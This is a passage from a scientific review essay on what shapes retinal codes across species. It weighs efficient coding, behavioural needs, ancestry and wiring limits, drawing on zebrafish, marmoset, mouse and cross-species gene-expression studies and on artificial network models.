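Zebrafish larvae provide a more complete case than the frog, because researchers have measured the prey, the cells and the behaviour. The larvae hunt single-celled organisms such as paramecia, which are less than a tenth of a millimetre long and nearly transparent to a human observer. Yoshimatsu, Schröder and colleagues filmed paramecia in an outdoor tank for *Fovea-like Photoreceptor Specializations Underlie Single UV Cone Driven Prey-Capture Behavior in Zebrafish* (2020). They used an ultraviolet filter matched to the fish's ultraviolet cones and a yellow filter matched to its red and green cones. In the yellow image, the background was sharp and the paramecia were hard to find. In the ultraviolet image, the background almost disappeared and the paramecia were bright moving specks.

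The researchers then held the heads of larvae still, let paramecia swim past and counted how often the larvae tried to catch them. The larvae made more attempts in ultraviolet light than in yellow light of matched intensity. This difference disappeared when the researchers destroyed the ultraviolet cones.

The cones themselves vary across the eye. In the strike zone, the part of the retina that views the upper front of the visual field, ultraviolet cones are about three times as dense as elsewhere. Their outer segments, the parts that absorb light, are also much longer, at 9.0 micrometres compared with 0.6 in neighbouring cones below the zone. The share of photons F that a cone catches depends on the length l of its outer segment in micrometres:

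F = 0.03·l / (2.3 + 0.03·l)

This gives about 0.8% for the shortest cones and 10.5% for the longest, roughly a 14-fold difference. Together with the greater density, this difference makes the strike zone about 42 times as sensitive to ultraviolet light as the least sensitive part of the eye. The larva needs this sensitivity because it begins to hunt at distances of up to 3.25 millimetres, where a paramecium spans only 1.8 degrees and usually falls on at most one ultraviolet cone.

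Cones in the strike zone also respond strongly to brief flashes of light, whereas ultraviolet cones in the upper part of the retina respond more to darkening. Yoshimatsu and colleagues suggest that these upper cones help the fish notice predators, which block ultraviolet light. In their model of the eye, a small bright target was easy to detect only in the strike zone, while a larger dark one was detectable everywhere. *Zebrafish Retinal Ganglion Cells Asymmetrically Encode Spectral and Temporal Information* reports that the strike zone's bias towards brightening continues in the retina's output, where ON circuits dominate that region's ganglion cells.

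According to the same study, larvae can still catch some prey without ultraviolet light, or even without ultraviolet cones, although destroying the cones greatly reduces their success. A single ultraviolet dot about the size of a nearby paramecium can set off hunting. *Characterization of postsynaptic glutamate transporter functionality in the zebrafish retinal first synapse* used such a dot to show that the response depends on the dot's intensity. These tests connect the retinal signal to an action, which the frog recordings did not do.

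Input statistics could still explain part of the pattern. *From perception to behavior*, a review of the hunting circuits, describes the distribution of photoreceptors in the zebrafish eye as adapted to the statistics of shallow rivers, where colour is plentiful at and below the horizon but scarce above it. The strike zone is harder to explain this way, because a paramecium at hunting distance covers only about one seven-thousandth of one eye's field of view, and the gradual change of brightness with depth dominates the ultraviolet image. It is not obvious why a code that weighted all ultraviolet information equally would devote so much capacity to specks. Settling the matter would require calculating the cone distribution that maximises information in such scenes and comparing it with the real one.

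### Correlated responses in marmosets and mice

The zebrafish case concerns signals that efficient coding might neglect. Other work tests one of the theory's central predictions, that ganglion cells should remove the correlations in natural scenes. Most earlier tests used still images or artificial patterns, but an animal's gaze keeps moving, and each shift replaces the image across the whole retina at once. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues, 2024) included these shifts in its tests.

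The researchers recorded from isolated retinas of three marmosets (small monkeys) and eight mice. They showed each retina photographs that moved as they would across that species' eye. For marmosets, the movements came from recordings of the animals' eyes as they looked at natural scenes with their heads held still. For mice, they came from the horizontal gaze of freely moving animals. The researchers then compared the firing of pairs of ganglion cells with the correlation between the corresponding points in the video.

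In the marmoset, the result depended on the cell type. Neighbouring OFF midget cells had largely independent responses, as the theory predicts. The responses of neighbouring ON parasol cells were almost as strongly correlated as the video itself. OFF parasol and ON midget cells fell in between. ON and OFF parasol cells also tended to fire together, even though ON cells respond to brightening and OFF cells to darkening.

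To find out whether the correlations made the code redundant, the researchers compared the information in each pair of responses with the information in the separate responses:

fractional redundancy = (I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂) / (the smaller of I₁ and I₂)

If two cells each carry 10 bits per second and together carry 18, the fractional redundancy is (10 + 10 − 18)/10 = 0.2. Some pairs of parasol cells exceeded this value. Redundancy was low in all four types when the stimulus was white noise, a flickering random pattern without the correlations of natural scenes.

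In a ganglion cell with a linear receptive field, light and dark patches within the centre cancel. Many ganglion cells instead receive signals from smaller subunits, probably bipolar cells, which pass on a strong response to their preferred change and little or nothing to the opposite change. Suppose an ON cell has four subunits, and a gaze shift brings light, dark, light and dark patches onto them (+1, −1, +1 and −1). A linear cell would add these up to 0. If each subunit passes on only positive values, the cell receives 2. An OFF cell at the same place, whose subunits pass on only the dark patches, also receives 2. When the gaze lands on gravel, ON and OFF cells across the whole patch therefore fire together, even though the patch's average brightness has not changed.

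Karamanlis and colleagues tested this explanation with two models of each cell, one with a linear centre and surround and one with nonlinear subunits. They fitted both models to responses to striped patterns, then used them to predict responses to the videos. The moments when the two models disagreed most contributed most of the correlation between parasol cells and accounted for the positive correlation between ON and OFF parasol cells. The correlations were strongest when the gaze landed where contrast inside the receptive field was high.

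The mouse retina showed much the same pattern in its alpha cells, a well-studied group of four ganglion cell types. The sustained OFF alpha cells removed most of the correlation, and the other three types did not. Here too, cells that pooled their inputs less linearly tended to remove less of the correlation.

The researchers propose that correlated firing helps to signal a feature. When a single ON cell fires, it could be responding to either a brighter patch or a texture, but if an OFF cell at the same place fires too, a texture is much more likely. The obvious defence of efficient coding is that repeating a signal in several cells protects it from noise. The researchers doubt this explanation because they worked at daylight levels, where responses were reliable, and the most strongly correlated cell types were especially reliable.

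That proposal remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure whether either animal uses these correlations. The study is therefore stronger evidence against decorrelation as a general rule than for behavioural needs shaping the code. It also does not explain differences between species, since marmosets and mice gave similar results despite living very differently. The videos for both species were made from the same standard collection of photographs, so the mouse videos had a mouse's movements but not a mouse's view of the ground. One possible species difference is that ON parasol cells were less linear than OFF parasol cells in marmosets, while earlier work on macaques had found the reverse. The researchers suggest that experimental conditions could also explain this.

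### Stronger surrounds that hardly whiten

If surrounds serve to remove correlations, they should be stronger when the input is more correlated. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, tested this in 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. They showed each retina white noise and then a natural movie with simulated eye movements. White noise has no correlations to remove, so an efficient retina would use little or no surround for it and a strong one for the movie.

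The researchers estimated each cell's receptive field twice, once from each stimulus. In all four groups of cells (OFF midget, OFF parasol, ON parasol and a mixed group of large OFF cells), the surround was stronger for the movie. The centres of OFF midget cells were also larger, as the theory predicts when fine detail is weak compared with noise. So far, the results support efficient coding.

The researchers then tested whether the stronger surrounds whitened the movie, as the theory requires. They passed the movie through each estimated receptive field and measured how much this flattened its spectrum. The effect was negligible in three of the four groups. In ON parasol cells, receptive fields estimated from the movie flattened the spectrum by 10%, and those estimated from white noise by 3%. (The paper's discussion gives 13% and 5%.) An artificial receptive field with a centre of the same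 size, adjusted to whiten the movie, flattened the spectrum by 88%, so the cells could have whitened the movie far more than they did.

| Marmoset cell type | Correlation between neighbours, Karamanlis and colleagues | Whitening by the receptive field, Vystrčilová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ON parasol | Almost as high as in the video | 10% |
| OFF parasol | Intermediate | Negligible |
| ON midget | Intermediate | Not measured |
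| OFF midget | Lowest | Negligible |

Together, the two studies show that the receptive fields of ON parasol cells whiten the most, yet these cells' responses are the most correlated. OFF midget cells have the least correlated responses, although their receptive fields hardly whiten at all. A linear receptive field is evidently a poor predictor of how correlated a cell's output will be, because the nonlinear steps can add or remove correlations. Most of the theoretical results supporting efficient coding concern linear or nearly linear filters.

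Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, and both used marmoset retinas, so the findings need confirmation by other groups and in other species. Vystrčilová and colleagues also had no third stimulus on which to compare the two receptive fields, so part of the apparent change could reflect how well each stimulus reveals a surround. The movie was 25% darker than the noise, but this does not explain the result, because lower light normally weakens surrounds. Vystrčilová and colleagues do not reject efficient coding, since eye movements or a threshold at the retina's output could also remove correlations. Their result concerns adaptation within one retina, but comparisons between species often infer from the presence of a surround that its purpose is whitening, and the result weakens that inference.

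### Weighting information by its use

Defenders of efficient coding can reply that these results refute only a narrow version of the theory. Virgili and Marre write that it "should not be reduced to decorrelation", and complete decorrelation is not optimal for a noisy retina. Correlations within one cell type might also make the whole population more efficient. Karamanlis and colleagues concede that correlated parasol cells might compensate for noise in midget cells, though they doubt that the brain combines the two signals in the way this would require.

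A bolder reply is that a cell type could maximise information about whatever matters for a task, such as the position of a cricket that a mouse is hunting, rather than information about the whole scene. This can lead to very different predictions, because it also changes what counts as noise. Virgili and Marre describe a study of flies in which the best detector for movement of the whole scene took a very different form once theorists counted every other change in the light as noise.

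The broader theory can accommodate the frog's bug detectors and the zebrafish's strike zone, as well as cells that fit neither labelled lines nor general-purpose coding. In the mouse, at least two ganglion cell types contribute to escape from an approaching object. One of them, the transient OFF alpha cell, also responds when the same image returns after a rapid eye movement. Virgili and Marre propose that each behaviour draws on several cell types and that each cell type can serve several behaviours. Labelled lines are then one extreme, and primate midget and parasol cells lie near the other.

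Including usefulness makes the theory harder to test. Say the best share of a retina's resources for a signal is proportional to *p* × *v*, where *p* is how often the signal occurs and *v* is how useful it is. If a retina devotes a share *a* to some signal, we can always make that share optimal by setting *v* in proportion to *a*/*p*. The theory therefore fits every possible retina unless something other than the retina determines *v*. Explanations of primate colour vision by the need to find fruit have the same problem.

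Researchers can determine v independently by studying behaviour. They can track an animal's eyes and body to reconstruct what it sees during a hunt, predict which ganglion cell types carry the most information about the prey, and then silence those types to see whether the animal hunts less well. The zebrafish work meets part of this standard. Earlier experiments had measured where in the visual field larvae detect prey best, and the strike zone receives light from that same region. Destroying the ultraviolet cones then impaired the behaviour they are thought to serve.

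Accepting this reply also means giving up part of the claim that input statistics explain the differences between retinas. If two species see similar scenes but a theorist needs different values of v to explain their retinas, the cause of the difference is behavioural, even if the theory is still called efficient coding. In an artificial network, p would correspond to the training data and v to the objective.

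Measuring v would still not separate the two explanations completely, because behaviour changes the inputs as well as their value. A hunting zebrafish larva turns its eyes inwards, which widens the region that both eyes see from 26 to 66 degrees and points the two strike zones at the prey. An animal that chases its food also sees the background sweep past, while one that sits still does not. Two species in the same pond can thus receive different input statistics because they behave differently, and a biologist who measured only the light reaching their eyes would attribute to the inputs a difference that began with behaviour.

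## The case that ancestry and circuit structure shape the code

Efficient coding and the behavioural explanation both concern the code that would serve an animal best, but its lineage may not be able to evolve that code. Every retina grows from inherited genes, and its output must pass through an optic nerve with a limited number of fibres to a brain of limited size. Biologists who stress these constraints expect retinas to be similar across species mainly because of shared ancestry. They also expect species that see much the same scenes to have different retinas, partly because their optic nerves or brains differ.

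### The same cell classes in 17 vertebrates

*Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* (Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues, 2023) compared retinal cells from 13 mammal species, a chick, a lizard, a zebrafish and a lamprey (a jawless fish). The mammals included three primates and four rodents, including a striped mouse. The researchers counted the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell. Nearly all cells in an animal carry the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones, so these counts show each cell's type.

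All 17 species had the same six cell classes, five of neurons and one of supporting cells called Müller glia. The researchers averaged the gene expression of each class in each species and compared the averages. A mouse's bipolar cells resembled a chick's bipolar cells more than they resembled the mouse's own ganglion cells. The genes that a class shared across species included many that cause young cells to develop into that class, such as *VSX2* in bipolar cells and *POU4F1* in ganglion cells.

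Efficient coding may explain why centre-surround receptive fields are so widespread, but not why such different animals build them with the same regulatory genes, since other genetic programmes could presumably produce the same filter. Common descent easily explains the shared genes, though it does not explain why each lineage kept them. The resulting cells may still work best, or changing the genes might disrupt too much else.

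Molecular differences also increased with evolutionary distance. For each class, the relationship was close to a power law:

D = a·t^b

Here D is the difference in gene expression between two species, t is their evolutionary distance, measured by changes in DNA that selection does not affect, and a and b are constants. The exponent b was between 0.23 and 0.35, so a tenfold increase in distance makes the difference only 1.7 to 2.2 times as large, whereas drift without selection would make it ten times as large.

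The curves accounted for an impressive 75% to 92% of the variation, but the data points are not independent because the same species appear in many of the pairs. Hahn and colleagues conclude that selection may have preserved some patterns of gene expression, favoured new ones, or both. Their analysis did not include habitat, so it can't show whether animals in similar light differ less than their ancestry would predict.

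### How the researchers matched cell types

A class such as the ganglion cells contains many types, which are harder to match across species than the classes are. Hahn and colleagues matched types in four steps.

1. They grouped the cells of each class into types separately for each species.
2. They kept only the genes with exactly one counterpart in every species under comparison, which left 6,693 genes for the 13 mammals.
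3. They adjusted the data to reduce differences that affected all of a species' cells.
4. They grouped the adjusted cells from all species together. They called the resulting groups orthotypes, and checked which types from each species fell into each one.

The third step is necessary because cells otherwise tend to group by species. Suppose type P expresses two genes at levels 5 and 1 in one species, and type Q expresses them at 1 and 5. In another species both genes are more active in every cell, so P has levels of 11 and 7 and Q has 7 and 11. In the raw numbers, P in the first species is closer to Q in the same species than to P in the second. After we subtract each gene's average within each species, P is at +2 and −2 in both. The actual method is more elaborate but serves the same purpose. It can also remove real differences between species, which makes types look more alike across species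 than they are.

Of 190 bipolar cell types in mammals, 91% fell mainly into one of 14 orthotypes. Of 408 ganglion cell types, 81% fell mainly into one of 21. As a check, the researchers looked at ganglion cells that contain melanopsin, a pigment that lets them detect light without photoreceptors. These cells help set the body clock and control the pupil. The method placed them in two neighbouring orthotypes, together with melanopsin cells from the chick and the lizard.

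A mouse bipolar cell called BC1B withdraws its connection to the photoreceptors soon after birth, so it receives no direct signal from them. Ten of the 13 mammals, as well as the chick and the lizard, had a type that matched BC1B and no other bipolar cell. This match is hard to explain by input statistics, because a theory about how best to encode scenes would not predict such a cell. The cell may still have a useful function, and the researchers matched it only by its genes.

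### Where the variation lies

The number of types varied more in the later stages of the retina than in the earlier ones. The last column of the table shows this variation as the standard deviation of the number of types per orthotype divided by the mean.

| Cell class | Types per species | Relative variation in types per orthotype |
|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptors | 3 to 4 | 0.05 |
| Horizontal cells | 1 to 2 | 0.22 |
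| Bipolar cells | 14 ± 2 | 0.40 |
| Ganglion cells | 29 ± 10 | 0.86 |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that the outer retina uses a conserved set of parts, while selection acts more strongly on the ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain. The shared parts support the case for ancestry because they suggest that lineages rarely replace the cells they inherit. The ganglion cells weaken it because they determine what the brain receives and vary most. Input statistics or behavioural needs could explain that variation, since both explanations concern the retina's output, but the data don't show what caused it.

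Some of the trend may come from the method. When the researchers changed how finely the software divided the cells, the number of bipolar cell groups stayed between 16 and 21, but the number of ganglion cell groups ranged from 26 to 46. (They also merged some similar groups, which may explain why the published numbers are lower.) The boundaries between ganglion cell types are therefore less certain, which could make the number of types appear to vary more.

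The outer retina also varies more outside the mammals. In *A cell atlas of the chick retina based on single-cell transcriptomics*, Yamagata, Yan and Sanes (2021) identified 136 cell types in the chick, all within the same six classes. Chicks have rods, four kinds of single cone, and double cones, which are tightly paired cells that make up about half of their photoreceptors. Most mammals have one kind of rod, two kinds of cone and no double cones. The six classes are therefore more stable than the types within them, and the cones a lineage inherits limit which colours its ganglion cells can compare.

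### Midget cells and their mouse counterparts

According to Hahn and colleagues, midget cells make up more than 80% of the ganglion cells in humans and macaques, though Ocko and colleagues used 52% for primates. Midget cells support sharp vision, and biologists had found no counterpart outside primates. The cells therefore seemed to have evolved only in primates, perhaps because sharp daytime vision favoured them.

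The orthotypes suggest otherwise. Midget and parasol cells matched the mouse's four types of alpha cell:

| Mouse type | Primate counterpart | Response to a lasting change in light |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained ON alpha | ON midget | Continues |
| Sustained OFF alpha | OFF midget | Continues |
| Transient ON alpha | ON parasol | Brief |
| Transient OFF alpha | OFF parasol | Brief |

The software paired ON cells with ON cells, OFF with OFF, and sustained with sustained, even though the researchers had given it no information about the cells' responses. The paired cells also branch in corresponding layers of the retina and receive signals from matching types of bipolar cell.

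In a separate test, Hahn and colleagues compared the pattern of gene expression among the four primate types with the pattern among sets of four mouse types. If the pairs share ancestors, the differences between midget and parasol cells, and between ON and OFF cells, should resemble those between their mouse counterparts. The researchers scored all 3,575,880 ways to assign four of the mouse's 45 ganglion cell types to the four primate types. The expected match, the alpha cells paired as in the table, ranked second. They judged the top match biologically implausible, so the score can be misleading, but the expected match is very unlikely to have ranked so high by chance alone. When they considered only mouse types with known responses, the alpha cells ranked first by a wide margin.

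The mouse counterparts of midget cells make up only about 2% of mouse ganglion cells, a share 40 times smaller than that of midget cells in primates. They are also among the largest ganglion cells in the mouse, whereas midget cells are tiny. Hahn and colleagues propose that the common ancestor of mammals already had these cell types, and that they became smaller and far more numerous as primates evolved. They link this change to a larger cortex, which can do more with a detailed, lightly processed image. Midget cells send their signals almost exclusively to a relay in the thalamus that supplies the visual cortex, while the mouse retina sends most of its output to the superior colliculus, which helps control reflexive movements.

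On this account, ancestry explains which cells primates had available, but not why those cells multiplied. The link to the cortex is a correlation within one lineage, and primates also differ from mice in eye size, diet and the light in which they are active.

### Why matching genes do not imply matching responses

Two ganglion cells can express similar genes, use the same receptors and release the same chemical messengers, yet send the brain different information. Suppose one cell receives signals from a single cone, another adds up signals from 100 cones, and stripes one cone wide fall on both groups of cones. The first cell's response depends on whether its cone is under a light or a dark stripe. The second cell receives signals from about 50 cones under light stripes and 50 under dark ones, which cancel if the cell simply adds them, so only the first cell can signal the stripes.

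Midget and alpha cells differ in roughly this way. Gene expression does not show how far a cell's branches extend, how many cones supply it or how large the image is on the retina, all of which affect its receptive field. Hahn and colleagues do point out that midget and sustained alpha cells both mostly signal contrast, and that parasol and transient alpha cells are both sensitive to motion. But cells that fit the same broad description can still differ greatly in what they signal.

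Recordings by Karamanlis and colleagues offer some further evidence. Among the types they tested, OFF midget cells in marmosets and sustained OFF alpha cells in mice were the ones that removed most of the correlation in natural scenes. Hahn and colleagues had matched these two types by their genes. We would expect matched types to behave alike if cells keep their ancestral function, but this is only one pair, and the videos for both species came from the same photographs.

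Cells can also do similar jobs without matching in the genes they express. Biologists have described bipolar cells that carry rod signals in mammals, chicks and zebrafish. Hahn and colleagues found that these cells formed a single orthotype across all the mammals, but that the chick and zebrafish cells were not part of it. The lineages may have evolved these cells independently, or the method may have missed a distant relationship, because the study included only one bird, one reptile and one bony fish, and distant species share fewer genes that researchers can compare.

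### A bottleneck between the eye and the brain

Wiring could also shape the code without any difference in ancestry. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) tested this with artificial networks, for which the images and the task could be kept the same. In each network, a model retina with two convolutional layers passed its output to a model brain with zero to four convolutional layers, followed by two layers that produced the answer. The researchers trained both parts together to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories, such as trucks and frogs.

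They varied the number of channels at the retina's output and the number of layers in the model brain. A channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at every position in the image, much like a ganglion cell type that covers the retina. For each design, they trained ten networks with different random starting weights.

With 32 output channels, most of the model retina's receptive fields were oriented, meaning they responded best to edges at a particular angle. With four, two or one, they became centre-surround, and oriented ones appeared in the first layer of the model's brain. Real visual systems have the same sequence, with centre-surround cells in the retina and oriented cells in the visual cortex. A plausible reason is that a round receptive field treats all angles alike, so a few of them can describe a spot in the image that would otherwise need a separate detector for each angle.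 The brain can then combine these round fields into edge detectors. In the trained networks, the oriented units did draw mainly on centre-surround units lined up along the preferred edge.

A narrow output limits both the number of cells and the number of cell types. To separate the two effects, Lindsey and colleagues kept the number of units at the model retina's output low but let each unit have its own filter. Centre-surround receptive fields still formed, and the units split into ON and OFF groups, so limiting the number of cells was enough to produce both results.

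With a one-channel "bottleneck", the model retina still sends one value for each pixel, so it does not reduce the image. Its output is narrow only compared with the 32-channel layers on either side. In the human eye, by contrast, about 100 photoreceptors share each optic nerve fibre.

### Small brains and large brains

The model's retina also became more linear as the researchers added layers to its brain. They measured linearity by how well a weighted sum of the pixels predicted the retina's responses. With one channel and the deepest brain, the weighted sum explained about 90% of the variation in the responses.

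Two further tests suggested why. A simple decoder could reconstruct the original image from the retina's output more accurately when the brain was deep, while a simple classifier could use that output to tell object categories apart more easily when the brain was shallow. If little processing follows the retina, it has to begin sorting the objects itself and loses detail in doing so, whereas a retina followed by a lot of processing can pass on a detailed image and leave the sorting to later layers.

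Lindsey and colleagues suggest that animals face the same trade-off. Frogs and salamanders, which have small brains, should have retinas that detect specific things, such as flies, while primates should have retinas that transmit the scene more faithfully. As evidence, they compare the most common ganglion cells in mice and primates. In mice, these are the W3 cells, which probably detect predators and make up 13% of ganglion cells. In primates, they are the midget cells, whose responses are close to linear.

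In Lindsey's experiment, every network had the same images and the same task, but the features still differed. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that shared inputs are enough to produce shared features. It does not show that inputs are unimportant, because the researchers never varied the images. Jun and colleagues changed the images while keeping the structure, and their model also changed. Lindsey's networks were small and all convolutional, so they covered much less variety than today's architectures do.

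The comparison with animals is less secure. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that parasol cells and some cat ganglion cells are nonlinear, even though primates and cats have large brains. Primates are therefore more safely described as having many nearly linear cells than as having a linear retina. The model also used still images, so it could not produce cells that detect movement, and it had at most four channels, far fewer than the ganglion cell types in a real retina.

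### Later tests

The 2019 study is early work of its kind. Later researchers have partly supported its main findings and complicated its explanation.

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, repeated the experiment with colour images. They needed extra regularisation, which discourages memorising during training, to reproduce the original accuracy. They counted a cell as spatially opponent if some striped patterns raised its response above its resting level and others lowered it, a rule that replaced judgement by eye. With a narrow bottleneck, almost all the cells in that layer were both spatially and colour opponent, while cells in the next layer mostly were not.

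This confirms that a bottleneck reorganises the network, but it does not show that a bottleneck produces centre-surround cells in particular, because edge detectors also count as spatially opponent. In an example network with four channels, three cells looked like edge detectors and the fourth looked like a centre-surround cell, but the rule classified the fourth as non-opponent. Harris and colleagues warn that such judgements by eye are open to dispute.

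Training raises a different problem. In backpropagation, the standard method, errors travel backwards through the network's layers and determine how each weight changes. A narrow layer therefore restricts the corrections that reach the retina as well as the signals that leave it. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, sent the errors back by a separate route so that they could restrict the corrections independently of the signals. In their model of the visual system, restricting the corrections produced centre-surround receptive fields, while a narrow layer with unrestricted corrections produced oriented ones. If this holds more widely, Lindsey's result may depend on how the networks learned rather than on the number of fibres. That would make the link to the optic nerve much weaker, because evolution did not train retinas by backpropagation.

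Other constraints can produce similar receptive fields. Ocko and colleagues, the same four researchers who ran the bottleneck study, had obtained receptive fields like those of primate ganglion cells by limiting total firing instead of the number of cells. Earlier work by Karklin and Simoncelli had produced centre-surround receptive fields with noisy images and a penalty on firing. But when Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a similar penalty to their own network without a bottleneck, its receptive fields stayed oriented. A centre-surround cell in an animal is therefore not enough to identify the constraint that produced it.

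The effect of depth has fared better. For *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, Slapik (2025) trained networks with two to five layers on the same collection of images, this time in colour and without a bottleneck. One measure was how strongly a first-layer feature preferred one category of object:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the feature's average response to its preferred category and m₂ is its average response to the others. A feature with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. Two-layer networks had more selective features than four-layer and five-layer networks, but the difference from three-layer networks was not statistically significant. A linear decoder also identified objects more accurately from the first layer of the two-layer networks than from the first layer of any deeper network.

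Slapik also found that networks had less selective features when they had to distinguish more categories. A small-brained animal that needs to distinguish only a few things, such as food, mates and predators, might therefore have specialised cells because its brain is small, because it makes few distinctions, or both. Comparing it with a large-brained animal would not separate these explanations.

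Built-in structure can also reduce how much a system has to learn. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes a comparison of fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks, in which networks with stronger built-in structure needed less data to reach a given performance. Inherited wiring may give a young animal a similar advantage, so selection could preserve it even where another code would suit the local scenes slightly better.

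### Predictions that separate the explanations

Ancestry, wiring limits and input statistics lead to different predictions. In the table, "alike" means that the ganglion cells respond the same way when tested in the same light. Each prediction assumes that one explanation accounts for the whole difference.

| Comparison | Input statistics | Ancestry | Wiring limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives that see different scenes, with similar optic nerves and brains | Different | Alike | Alike |
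| Distant relatives that see similar scenes, with similar optic nerves and brains | Alike | Different | Alike |
| Close relatives that see similar scenes, with different optic nerves or brains | Alike | Alike | Different |

If ancestry shapes the code, new abilities should also usually come from changes in the size or number of existing cell types, as Hahn and colleagues propose for midget cells. A ganglion cell type that arose in one lineage without any precursor would be evidence against this. Candidates include the 79 mammalian ganglion cell types that did not fall mainly into one orthotype, although some may reflect uncertain boundaries between types.

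To test the effect of wiring, Lindsey and colleagues propose recording from complete populations of ganglion cells in several species while showing the animals the same natural scenes. If brain size matters as their network results suggest, the share of nearly linear cells should rise with the amount of brain devoted to vision, even among species in the same habitat.

Ancestry is hard to separate from input statistics because close relatives usually live in similar places. Either could explain the differences between a monkey's retina and a frog's. The most informative animals are close relatives that have recently moved into habitats with different light, since they inherited nearly the same cells.

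## What changes when ancestry is held nearly fixed

Two species that separated recently began with the same retina. Anything both inherited unchanged cannot explain how they differ today, so comparing them largely rules out ancestry as an explanation for their differences.

Other comparisons control for ancestry more tightly. Males and females of one species share nearly all their genes. Different parts of one retina share all of them and send their signals through the same optic nerve to the same brain. But because the lens inverts the image, the lower part of the retina receives light from the sky and the upper part receives light from the ground.

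The table sets out what four such comparisons hold fixed.

| Comparison | Ancestry | Optic nerve and brain | Visual inputs | Behavioural needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-active and nocturnal mice | Nearly the same | Larger visual centres in the day-active species | Different | Different |
| Fly species with different habits | Related, some only distantly | Not compared | Different | Different |
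| Males and females of one fly species | Almost identical | Not compared | Same habitat, but different movement | Different |
| Upper and lower parts of one mouse's retina | Identical | Identical | Different | Different |

The main weakness, as the last two columns show, is that visual inputs and behavioural needs nearly always differ together. For example, the upper half of a mouse's view is brighter than the lower half, and it is also where hawks appear. Chance is also a problem when comparing only two species. They differ in one obvious habit but in hundreds of measurable details of the retina, some of which would differ even if both species were nocturnal.

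### A mouse that is active by day

The four-striped mouse, *Rhabdomys pumilio*, lives in sub-Saharan Africa and is active by day. The laboratory mouse, *Mus musculus*, belongs to the same rodent family and, like most of its members, is nocturnal. The two are similar in size and diet, but the striped mouse has a retina dominated by cones, a lens that blocks ultraviolet light, and larger visual centres in its brain. In *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents*, Allen, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined how this larger visual system changes the visual code.

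The researchers recorded from anaesthetised animals, in the part of the thalamus that relays retinal signals to the visual cortex. They found 611 light-responsive units in striped mice and 422 in laboratory mice. A unit is a signal that appears to come from one neuron. Each animal faced a screen that brightened and darkened in a fixed sequence, including flicker that gradually sped up and flicker that gradually increased in contrast. The screen was about as bright as a cloudy day for both species, so adaptation to different light levels cannot explain the results.

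The researchers pooled the units from both species and used software to cluster them by the shape of their responses. Twelve of the 15 clusters contained units from both species, and the average response within each shared cluster was similar in the two. If the species had entirely different codes, no cluster would have contained both. But the proportion of units in each cluster differed greatly between the species. The three most common clusters in the striped mouse consisted of brief ON-OFF responses and contained only four units from the laboratory mouse. The four most common clusters in the laboratory mouse, mostly sustained ON responses, contained only 21 units from the striped mouse.

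| Measurement | Laboratory mouse | Striped mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamic units that add up light nonlinearly | About 25% | At least 60% |
| Thalamic units in clusters that prefer middle rates of flicker | About 33% | More than 50% |
| Median receptive field diameter | 5.54 degrees | 5.20 degrees |
| Median delay of the response | 186 milliseconds | 134 milliseconds |
| Cones as a share of photoreceptors | About 3% | More than 65% |
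| Rod bipolar cells as a share of bipolar cells | About 43% | About 3.5% |

The striped mouse also sees finer detail. Allen and colleagues showed the animals an expanding disc overhead, filled with stripes whose average brightness matched the background, so that only an animal that could resolve the stripes would freeze or flee. Striped mice reacted to stripes more than twice as fine as the established limit for laboratory mice. Their receptive fields were only 6% smaller than those of laboratory mice, which is too small a difference to explain the finer vision.

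Part of the explanation is that receptive fields overlap more in the striped mouse, so more cells sample each part of the scene. The other part is nonlinearity. The researchers showed a striped pattern whose light and dark stripes swapped places and back again once a second. A linear cell hardly responds when the stripes are much narrower than its receptive field, but a cell with nonlinear subunits fires at both swaps, so twice per cycle. The researchers compared the two rhythms in each unit's firing:

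linearity index = (response at 1 cycle per second) / (response at 2 cycles per second)

A value below 1 marks a nonlinear unit. Most striped-mouse units still responded to the finest pattern tested, at 1.2 cycles per degree. About six cycles of that pattern fit inside a typical receptive field.

This result counts against one prediction that Lindsey and colleagues made from wiring limits, that the share of nearly linear cells rises with the amount of brain devoted to vision. Of the two species, the striped mouse has the larger visual centres but the less linear code. One pair of species cannot refute a general trend, and the recordings came from the thalamus, not the retina, but the difference is large and opposite to the prediction.

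### Shared cell types in new proportions

Allen and colleagues measured the whole eye's electrical response to a pulse of light, because the thalamus could have produced the ON-OFF responses itself by combining separate ON and OFF signals from the retina. ON bipolar cells produce a wave when the light appears, and OFF bipolar cells produce one when it disappears. The ON wave dominated in laboratory mice, while the OFF wave was at least as prominent in striped mice. The shift towards OFF responses therefore begins in the retina.

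A comparison of gene expression, using the same kind of data as the 17-species atlas, found that nearly all the striped mouse's cell types had a counterpart in the laboratory mouse, but the OFF bipolar types were more common in the striped mouse. Their share of all bipolar cells was higher by nearly as much as the rod bipolar cells' share was lower, while the share of ON bipolar cells that serve cones was about the same in both species. Because shares must add up to 100%, a scarcity of rod bipolar cells alone would have raised both the ON and OFF shares by about 70%. Having many cones does not automatically make rod bipolar cells rare, since some other species have many of both.

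The ganglion cells changed in the same direction. The eight most common ON types in the laboratory mouse were all rarer in the striped mouse, while most OFF and ON-OFF types were more common. Ganglion cells that contain melanopsin were about a fifth as dense. Allen and colleagues conclude that evolution can change what a visual system computes by adjusting the proportions of existing cell types. This fits the prediction from ancestry that new abilities usually come from cell types an animal's ancestors already had.

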